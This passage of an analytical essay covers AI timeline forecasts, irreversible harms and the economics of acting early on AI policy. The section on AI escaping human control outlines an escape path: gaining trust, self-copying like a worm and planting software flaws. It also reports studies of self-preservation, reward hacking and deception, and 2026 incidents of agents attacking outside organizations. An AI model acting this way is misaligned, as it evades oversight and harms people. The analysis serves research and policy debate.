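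The title suggests more confidence in the year than the team had. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and that other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. The most likely year can come before the median. If someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, gives 2028 and 2029 15 percent each, and spreads the other half over the following decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. FutureSearch (2025), a company that worked on the accompanying forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the rest of the team expected.

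By November 2025, Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI in the 2020s. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took this as proof that American policy and investment had been based on a myth. He wrote that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term.

A month later the group released a new model, which predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the shift more to a change in the model than to new evidence. The new model assumes that AI will speed up research less before it can do all of the research itself.

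The dates then moved back. The table gives the medians for the automated coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the change in April. METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend, and the latest models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much, he also lowered the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. Lowering that requirement alone removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months.

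Going from that spring's 1.5 hours to a working year would take more than ten doublings. At four months each, they would last until about autumn 2029. Kokotajlo had to assume that the doublings would become shorter to reach mid-2028, and the METR data available then were not enough to determine whether they would.

For August, the group added a method that doesn't depend on time horizons. It starts from the speedup that AI gives a company's programmers, and assumes that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time until an automated coder is then

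T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the present speedup, U the speedup at which the company no longer needs its programmers, and d the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. This gives about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The result depends heavily on u, which nobody can measure well. Anthropic's employees had reported a fourfold speedup, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. The top of the range in METR's latest trial, which METR considers biased downward, was 1.2, and that would delay it until May 2029.

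Kokotajlo found it encouraging that the old method, the new one and an extrapolation of AI companies' revenue all gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three himself. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

### The November 2026 update

METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research changed the forecasts within days. In their November 10 update, Lifland and colleagues all expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder, an earlier milestone in the group's model, had been 2030. The group released the update quickly because it was urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to change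 the main conclusions.

| Extrapolation | AI replaces human researchers |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index adds more speedup than the one before | July or December 2027 |
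| Davidson's simple feedback model, if progress in software can sustain itself | 2027 |
| The group's existing model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The first calculation extends the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, with no further help from automation. It therefore depends only on the faster pace continuing, whether or not AI caused the acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace came mainly from a training method that is about to run out of easy gains, which would be consistent with nostalgebraist's objection, the date from this calculation is also too early.

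The last calculation has a different weakness. The group runs its model many times with different settings to produce possible futures, and it kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large below 4 percent, so the group discarded nearly all the runs. A model that assigns such a low probability to what then happens is probably flawed, and selecting the runs that match the present doesn't fix the flaw. The result is also sensitive to the filter, since the date moved later when the group additionally required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May.

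The group looked for what went wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Part of the problem may be the December revision, which had moved the dates later by assuming less early speedup from AI. METR then found more early speedup than the revised model predicted.

The six calculations provide less support than six independent ones would, because they share much of their evidence. Most rest on Anthropic's figures or on METR's reading of them, so one mistake about Anthropic could move several of the dates together. The range of 35 to 65 percent for automating all white-collar work before 2028 covers the members' different views, and at the lower end that outcome is less likely than not.

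### Who has been right so far

Expert panels have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's earlier finding that experts and superforecasters expected too little progress on three well-known benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The same thing happened during the spring 2026 survey. The median expert expected the best 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but on May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

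In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, since what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and his own figures for the end of 2026 turned out too low.

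This is good evidence about one- or two-year forecasts of measurable things, but weaker evidence about forecasts of a date in the 2040s. The best evidence for superforecasters' skill also covers short periods. In a 2015 study, they judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Nobody has shown that this skill extends to decades.

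In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the combined answers of people who follow AI closely were about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Forecasts of AGI have moved both later and earlier. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain and gave a median date of 2050. Davidson's later model originally gave 2040, but with updated figures for computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

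In February 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events had moved at about two-thirds of the pace in its own scenario, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied too much on benchmark scores and data centers. AI's speedup of research, which matters most to the scenario, had reached only 17 percent of the prediction. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. By August the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. It also admitted that the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario expected.

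Then METR published a report from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, the group's early description of this part of the scenario was more accurate than its later correction. That doesn't confirm the rest of the scenario, whose most important events are still in the future.

### Why the medians move so much

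In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2032. Eleven months later, he expected a more advanced system in 2027, about five years before that date.

His full forecast had been less misleading. In December he gave a 10 percent chance that the coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive until after 2085. When a forecast is that wide, the spread is more informative than the median, which can move by years after a moderate change in the evidence.

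Forecasts can also move later. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there was a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50 percent chance by the start of 2033. He had thought models might reach time horizons of eight hours that year. GPT-5 reached little more than two, and in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he cut the two figures to 15 and 45 percent. If his probability rises at a steady rate, his median moved by only about eight months, but the chance of the early outcome, the one that would catch a legislature unprepared, fell by two-fifths.

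*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for such changes. When progress is exponential, a small difference in how fast it accelerates can greatly change when a milestone arrives. The December revision moved the median by three to five years with fairly little new evidence, so any single date from the group should be treated as uncertain by at least that much because of the choice of model alone.

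The forecasts still have some value. All three dates in Kokotajlo's table fall within four years of when he made them, while the panel's 25 percent date is thirteen years away. Their disagreement about the next few years is far larger than the changes either has made to its own forecasts.

### Reasons for doubt after November

Mowshowitz agrees that METR's report should make people expect faster progress, but he still puts the chance of an AI that can replace researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks some people who had ignored earlier warnings overreacted to one report and treated full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an AI that can replace researchers existed by the end of 2028.

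Naam is much more skeptical. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of task that AI can complete in real research with 80 percent success by a factor of more than 100. He recognizes that exponential growth can close such a gap quickly, since a factor of 100 is about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, reality is a little over two years behind the scenario.

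He mainly argues that they take much longer. On the earlier rough estimates from OpenAI's figures, seven doublings would take more than thirteen years at 80 percent success, but about three years at 50 percent. The dispute is therefore partly about how reliable an AI researcher has to be before a company can do without people.

Members of the AI Futures Project had also listed reasons for caution in August, and the November report addresses only some of them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland moved his dates later than the model's because the model might contain unknown mistakes and good training data might run short. Brendan Halstead thought progress could stall if companies could not make even highly skilled AI systems trustworthy enough to work alone. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, after the 12-month period METR considered.

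Many researchers also doubt that current methods are enough to reach AGI. In the Cybernews survey, 52 percent thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough and 19 percent thought existing methods were sufficient. Extending a trend can't show when a breakthrough will come, although AI that speeds up research might bring one sooner.

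## What would make a change hard to reverse

A government that waits for forecasters to agree may wait for many years. How serious that delay is depends on whether people can undo the changes AI causes in the meantime. The argument for early action that emerged in 2023 depends on some of the consequences being hard to reverse, but people use that phrase for quite different situations.

### Irreversible, expensive or too late

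A change is irreversible in the strict sense only if nobody can undo it. For example, an extinct species stays extinct, and a secret can't become secret again once a newspaper has printed it.

Other changes stay in place because undoing them would cost too much. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the two rails. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between companies that had built incompatible lines. American railways had more than twenty gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. To change its gauge today, a country would have to rebuild its tracks and trains together. This is called lock-in, and it often depends less on how good the original choice was than on the money and habits that built up around it.

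People can also reverse a change too late to help those it has already harmed. Bans on leaded gasoline protected children born afterward, but they did not undo the brain damage in children who had already breathed in the lead. A government can save up for an expensive reversal and partly compensate the victims of a late one, but it must either prevent an irreversible change or live with it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

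David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, he argued, changing the technology is slow and expensive.

One of Collingridge's examples was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but suburbs, filling stations and supermarkets have grown up around the car, and changing one means changing the others.

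Collingridge thought that better forecasting couldn't solve this. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix at little expense. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe related advice, such as preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialized and costly infrastructure. Frontier AI does badly by that standard, since a handful of companies train the models in enormous data centers.

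Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some kind of forecast. In 1908 nobody could have said what monitoring air pollution would cost, or whether the pollution would be bad enough to justify it. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because knowledge comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car were much easier to predict in 1990 than those of the gasoline car were in 1908. AI is probably somewhere in between. Researchers can describe several ways it might become hard to correct, but they can't say how likely each one is.

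### Corrections that came after the harm

A common reply is that people have corrected most technologies after seeing what went wrong. Leaded gasoline supports this view. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s, and the United States started to phase it out in the 1970s. In 2021 the UN Environment Programme announced that the last country had stopped selling leaded gasoline for cars. The correction took almost a century, but it worked without anyone having to give up driving.

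The phase-out of leaded gasoline worked for reasons that may not apply to AI. Refiners had another way to make gasoline. Governments could order them to stop adding lead, and refiners couldn't hide their refineries. Once they stopped, cars no longer put new lead into the air. The harm also grew slowly enough for governments to catch up eventually.

Any correction takes time, because people have to notice the harm, agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose these steps take four years, and 1,000 organizations depend on a faulty AI product when the harm begins. If that number doubles every two years, 4,000 organizations will depend on the product by the time it is corrected. If it doubles every six months, 256,000 will. Growth that fast would eventually have to slow, but the correction would already have become far more expensive.

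Bengio and colleagues make a similar comparison with climate change. People took decades to acknowledge and confront it, and they warn that decades could be too long for AI. AI might also help people find and repair faults faster, but it is harder to see how it would speed up a negotiation between governments that distrust each other.

### Published model weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are stored in computer files. Some companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, have published the weights of strong models so that anyone can download them and run the models on their own machines. Others keep the files private and let customers use the model over the internet.

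Suppose that a month after release, someone discovers that a model is very good at designing a dangerous virus. A company that kept the model's weights, the files needed to run it, to itself can block such requests or withdraw the model the same day. If it published the weights, thousands of people may already have copies that the company cannot delete, and those people can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. A leak has the same effect as publication. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and Meta had no way to get them back.

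Publishing a model can't be undone, but the resulting harm may be reversible. The model does nothing until someone runs it, and running a very large one takes expensive hardware. If the model can find flaws in software, people can fix those flaws, which makes it much less dangerous. This works less well in biology, because people can't quickly fix the vulnerabilities in everyone's body.

The time it takes to fix software flaws matters more when AI progress is fast. If published models gain an ability a year after the best private ones, software companies have a year to use the private models to find and fix flaws in their own products. If the gap is six weeks, many won't finish. Unlike leaded gasoline, a published model remains available even if its producer is stopped. This permanence also has an advantage, because no company or government can take the model away from the people who use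 it.

### Dependence under competition

Bengio and colleagues expect that as AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies might have to use it widely and reduce human checks on its decisions, or lose to competitors who do. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power.

An insurer might replace its 200 claims assessors with AI because its rivals have done so and now charge less. Three years later, it finds that the system makes a serious kind of mistake. By then the assessors have other jobs, and no one has trained new ones. The insurer can rebuild the department, but while it does, it pays costs that its rivals don't. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the loss of skills can begin even before the AI is good enough to do the work. If students expect AI to take over claims assessment, they won't study it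 and firms won't pay to train them, and the resulting shortage of assessors becomes a reason to use AI.

This kind of change is hard to undo but not irreversible. A legislature can remove much of the competitive pressure by requiring every insurer to keep human assessors, so that none is put at a disadvantage by doing so. The mechanism is more worrying in war because no legislature has authority over both sides. A country that puts people back into its military decisions may become slower than its enemy, and it can't easily check whether the enemy has done the same.

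Most businesses could probably still do without AI, since most American firms don't yet use it. Armies disclose much less about their use of it.

Fast adoption can make a change easier or harder to reverse. If AI replaces a profession in two years, most of its former members still remember how to do the work, whereas few do if it takes thirty years. But in a fast race, each company has to adopt AI before it can see how the first adopters fared, so a whole industry can make the same mistake at once. The comparison with past technologies holds fairly well if a better model can fix the fault, just as unleaded gasoline worked in existing cars. It holds less well if people decide that depending on AI was itself the mistake, because undoing that dependence is more like trying to remove cars from a suburb.

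### AI systems that escape human control

People could lose the ability to correct AI more directly if the AI resists correction. Bengio and colleagues describe how this might happen. Developers train a system that pursues a goal they didn't intend. The system gains people's trust, acquires money and finds human or AI allies. It copies itself onto servers around the world, as computer worms do, and plants flaws in the software it writes to exploit later. People who want to stop it then have to find every copy while the system works against them.

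In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how good the evidence is that AI has the abilities it would need to escape control. They took eight properties from published accounts of how this might happen and chose 19 recent studies that had tested for them. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to grade.

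Three of the researchers separately graded each combination on whether the experiment measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all the important parts of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They graded each point "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled differences by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the evidence speculative. Mostly cautious grades made the property weakly plausible if the study found it and weakly implausible if it didn't. Mostly reasonable grades made the judgment strong. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies for each property and repeated the exercise with stricter and more lenient grading.

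| Property | Studies | Judgment | Stricter grading | More lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals without step-by-step direction) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
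| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
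| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. The studies of self-preservation show why the grades are low. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in invented crises, and models acted to avoid being shut down. But the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given.

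Autonomous replication probably matters most for whether a change can be reversed, because a system that can't copy itself elsewhere can be switched off. The two studies of it reached different conclusions. Pan and colleagues found signs of the ability, while Black and colleagues found that models fell short on some of the tasks it requires. Neither showed a model surviving on its own against realistic obstacles. A fully realistic test would mean letting a model try to escape, which no responsible researcher would do, so there may never be good evidence before a model actually escapes.

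In a study of reward hacking, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models went on to rewrite the program that scored them, without being taught to. They did this in less than 1 percent of cases, but further training meant to remove the habit did not eliminate it.

The review's lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, and the team favored influential studies, which tend to have striking results. Both would make a finding of danger more likely, so the review's modest conclusion is fairly credible. The graders also saw some of the same AI-generated criticisms of the studies, so their grades were not fully independent. A larger problem is that the studies tested no models released after mid-2025. The judgment on situational awareness already looks out of date, given how often Astra could tell that it was being tested.

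### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at two laboratories reached computers outside their test environments, which gave people some practice in correcting such a failure. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press.

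The companies stopped the agents once they knew what was happening, and OpenAI later paused some of its work to improve its security. The dates suggest that noticing the incidents took longer than stopping them, but they don't show exactly how long each one went unnoticed, because a company may discover an incident well before announcing it. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim reported the attack before the company responsible knew that its agents had done it.

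These cases are weak evidence that people could recover from a deliberate escape. METR concluded in August that the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the agents' test was scored. The agents were running on the computers of their developer, OpenAI, which could shut them down. A system trying to survive would have used the same days or weeks to copy itself elsewhere. Faster and more capable agents could also do more before anyone noticed.

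Uuk and colleagues cite a scale by Stix and colleagues that separates how severe a loss of control is from how hard it is to interrupt. On that scale, the 2026 incidents were easy to interrupt, and their severity is debatable. Nobody has yet had to deal with a case that was hard to interrupt. The record is also biased, because it contains only incidents that someone discovered.

Past corrections are least helpful as a guide to this mechanism. Lead, for example, couldn't evade a government's ban by moving itself to another country. Computer worms are a closer comparison because they spread by themselves and avoid detection. People have kept the internet working in spite of them, but a capable AI system, unlike a worm with a fixed program, could examine the defense and try something else.

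### Power that a few people entrench

AI might also stay under human control but under the control of very few people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI, which they define as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would make it possible for an institution to keep the same goals for millions of years. They describe roughly how it could be done:

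1. A group gains military and economic dominance over everyone else.
2. It stores a detailed account of its goals in AI systems and keeps copies in many places.
3. It replaces soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that share those goals.
4. It checks these systems against fresh copies of the originals, so that their goals don't drift.
5. It watches everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from arming.

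The second step is the easiest to believe, because computers can already protect data in this way. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of damage, and damage to one copy doesn't affect the others, the chance that most of three copies are damaged is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000.

The evidence is mostly historical. Rulers have often wanted permanent power, but they have lost power for reasons that AI might remove. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but they couldn't have done so if one power had already controlled the world. Leaders die and their successors change course, whereas an AI system doesn't age. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd or join a coup, but an AI system built to obey would not refuse. The importance of aging is disputed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the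 largest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it. They are less sure that its AI systems would reliably keep the intended goals, because nobody yet knows how to make an advanced system do that. If it can't be done, the would-be rulers may lose control of their systems. The plan also requires a dominant group at the start, and at present several companies and at least two powerful countries compete at the frontier. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, takes the idea seriously but lists lock-in among the weakest points of its author's case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

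The case for early action also doesn't depend on a regime lasting millions of years. A regime that nobody can remove for sixty years is irreversible for most people who live under it. Such a regime wouldn't need the whole design at once, because it could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to strengthen its hold.

Faster AI progress makes the first step easier. If progress becomes twice as fast, a six-month lead gives as much advantage as a one-year lead did before, while rivals still need about as long to notice and form an alliance. Past revolutions and liberations give real reason to hope that people could recover, as long as some outside power can intervene or the rulers still depend on people who can refuse. If neither condition holds, we can infer little from that history about whether people could recover.

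### Losing influence without any single event

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebels and nobody seizes power. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, wages and other pay for labor have made up about 60 percent of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.

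If AI did most of the work, much of the income from that work would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments would collect more of their taxes from AI profits and have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. AI systems would also write more of the news and entertainment, which used to spread only if people passed it on. Each change would make the others easier, since companies that had grown rich from AI could pay for lobbying and advertising that promote it.

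Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the government tax AI companies and give the money to everyone would move the problem rather than solve it. Citizens would then rely on the state for their income and need to trust it more, but they would lose their influence over it because it would no longer depend on them.

Their best evidence comes from governments funded by oil, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Norway, an important exception, had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. This suggests that countries could protect people's influence if they act before the money arrives.

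Jedlička objects that the account includes only the feedback that makes things worse, when people also notice what is happening and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. He also expects countries to differ, and the European Union, with its strong protection for workers, may absorb the shock better than the United States. He therefore thinks a loss of influence that is both global and permanent is unlikely.

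This criticism is fair, and it shows that the outcome isn't inevitable, but not that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself notes that the machine breakers often had little lasting effect. The Hollywood strike put pressure on the studios because they still needed writers. If AI can do the strikers' work, a strike does the employer little harm. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with AI surveillance and AI police might stop protests before they grow. People therefore have the most power to correct this change early on, although they have less reason to do so then than they will later.

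The early signs of automation may be encouraging. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. Faster automation leaves people less time between the fall in wages and the loss of their bargaining power. Earlier societies corrected the harms of industrialization over several generations, through unions, elections and labor laws, but factory owners needed their workers throughout that period.

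Almost all of this rests on argument rather than measurement, and Uuk and colleagues excluded this kind of loss of control from their review. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as the share of the economy produced by AI and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. National accounts divide income between labor and capital and do not count AI separately, so governments would have to start collecting the figures before they could watch for such a decline.

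## How a forecast changes the case for acting early

Some of the changes AI might cause would be hard to undo. When a government should start protecting people from them depends partly on that, but also on how long the protection takes to put in place and how likely the danger is to arrive in each of the coming years. The median of a forecast, the figure people usually quote, contains little of this information.

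### What a year's head start is worth

Suppose a protective measure has a lead time of L years. If a government starts today, the measure takes effect in L years, and if it starts a year from now, in L + 1 years. A dangerous capability that arrives before L comes too soon for the measure in both cases. One that arrives after L + 1 meets a finished measure in both cases. Starting today therefore helps only if the capability arrives between those two dates, and the expected gain is

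gain = p × e × H

where p is the probability of arrival between L and L + 1 years from now, e the share of the harm that the measure prevents, and H the harm without it. The cost of starting today is one extra year's expense, plus whatever the government would have learned by waiting.

In this example, the harm is 1,000, and the measure has an effectiveness of 0.2 and a yearly cost of 1, so the harm equals a thousand years of spending on the measure. If the capability were certain to arrive between the two dates, starting today would gain 200. Forecast A gives the capability a 2 percent chance of arriving each year until it arrives, which puts the median about 34 years away. Forecast B puts the chance of arrival at 60, 30, 5 and 1 percent for the first four years, respectively, with a 4 percent chance that the capability arrives later or never.

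| Lead time | Forecast | Chance of arrival between L and L + 1 | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | A | 1.9% | 3.8 |
| 3 years | B | 1% | 2 |
| 6 months | A | 2% | 4 |
| 6 months | B | 45% | 90 |

With a lead time of three years, only arrival in the fourth year counts. Under Forecast A, the probability of this is 0.98³ × 0.02, or 1.9 percent. With a lead time of six months, arrival counts if it falls in the second half of the first year or the first half of the second. If arrival is equally likely at any point within a year, the probability of this under Forecast B is 30 + 15 = 45 percent.

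An official who expects the capability in three decades has more reason to start the three-year law today than one who expects it within months. A late median can justify early action because even a small yearly chance of a very large harm can outweigh the yearly cost. In this example, starting now is worthwhile as long as the yearly chance is above roughly 0.5 percent, which corresponds to a median about 140 years away. This result depends on how effective the law is assumed to be. If it prevented 2 percent of the harm instead of 20, it would gain only 0.38 under Forecast A, and the government would do better to wait.

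Under Forecast B, the capability has a 95 percent chance of arriving before the three-year law takes effect. Starting the law today still gains slightly more than it costs, but the six-month measure gains 45 times as much. A very short timeline therefore favors measures that people can finish quickly, such as closing known security holes or giving outside evaluators access to a company. The laws described earlier took one to seven years.

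The other way to make a slow law useful is to delay the capability, but some years of delay add much more than others. Suppose a government has started the three-year law and can push back every date in Forecast B. A one-year delay raises the chance that the law is ready in time from 5 to 10 percent, for a gain of 10. A two-year delay raises the chance to 40 percent, for a total gain of 70. A three-year delay makes it certain that the law will be ready, for a total gain of 190. The third year therefore adds 120, twelve times as much as the first. A short pause may still be worthwhile because companies can use it for quick repairs, but it does little for a law that needs a much longer one.

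An official doesn't have to decide which forecast is right. If A and B seem equally likely, averaging the gains gives 2.9 for the slow law and 47 for the quick measure. Both averages exceed the yearly cost of 1, so on these numbers the government should start both policies.

Waiting can still be the better choice if legislators learn enough from it. Suppose another year of evidence would let them write a law that prevents 25 percent of the harm. The improvement is worth 50 if the capability arrives after the fourth year, which has a 92 percent chance under Forecast A. Waiting therefore gains about 46 on average and gives up only 3.8. But this assumes that legislators can't change the first version. If they can amend it, they can pass a law now and add the improvement a year later, so it takes effect as early as it would have if they had waited. Under a long timeline, the case for acting early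 therefore depends heavily on whether the law is easy to amend.

### Option value

Economists worked out the general theory of such decisions in the 1970s while studying the environment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a piece of wilderness. The owner can always build later but can't restore the wilderness after building. They showed that if the owner expects to learn more about the wilderness's worth, an expected profit isn't enough reason to build now, even if the owner doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

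Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a new model, which it can't take back. The model is equally likely to be harmless, in which case publishing brings a benefit of 100, or dangerous, in which case publishing does harm of 80. Publishing now has an expected gain of 10, so it looks sensible. Now suppose the company could find out which is true by testing the model for a year, and that the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, to 90. It would then publish only a harmless model, and its expected gain would be half of 90, or 45. The option to wait is worth the difference, 35, which is much more than the 10 expected from publishing now.

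If the company would learn nothing from a year of testing, waiting would only shrink the benefit, and it should publish at once. It should also publish at once if it could withdraw the model after a year, because that would limit the harm to 8 and make publishing now worth 46. Waiting has option value only if a mistake would be hard to reverse and people learn something useful while they wait.

Both sides of the dispute over AI can use this argument. One side wants to wait before releasing a powerful system, and the other wants to wait before passing a law that may be hard to repeal. In 2000, the economist Robert Pindyck pointed out the same conflict in environmental policy. Pollution may be permanent, which favors acting early, but companies cannot recover the money they spend on complying with a rule, which favors waiting.

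A rule can also do lasting damage by discouraging people from starting new work. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Repealing a rule doesn't recover the years in which companies did not develop new implants, or help patients who died in the meantime. In the example of the published model, waiting a year would be worth no more than publishing at once if the delay destroyed 80 percent of the benefit, perhaps because many of the people it would have helped had died.

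Option value therefore gives no general reason to act early or to wait, but it does give a reason to prefer measures that are easy to reverse. A legislature could make a licensing rule expire after five years unless legislators vote to renew it, or have the rule apply only when a model reaches a specified ability. These designs protect more against a needless rule than against lost benefits, because ending a rule doesn't restore the benefits already lost.

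### Slower adoption or faster learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, many sectors of the economy choose when to switch to a more productive technology that might turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched may not be able to switch back.

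They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. The pace can rise because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. If there is an even chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, then the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 25 percent after five years without a disaster and to about 10 percent after ten.

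Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This is because a sector that can't switch back after a disaster keeps suffering damage that grows as fast as the technology improves. Firms on their own would adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage they cause. A single tax on its use would help but generally isn't enough, since some sectors are more dangerous than others. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively recommend combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular sectors.

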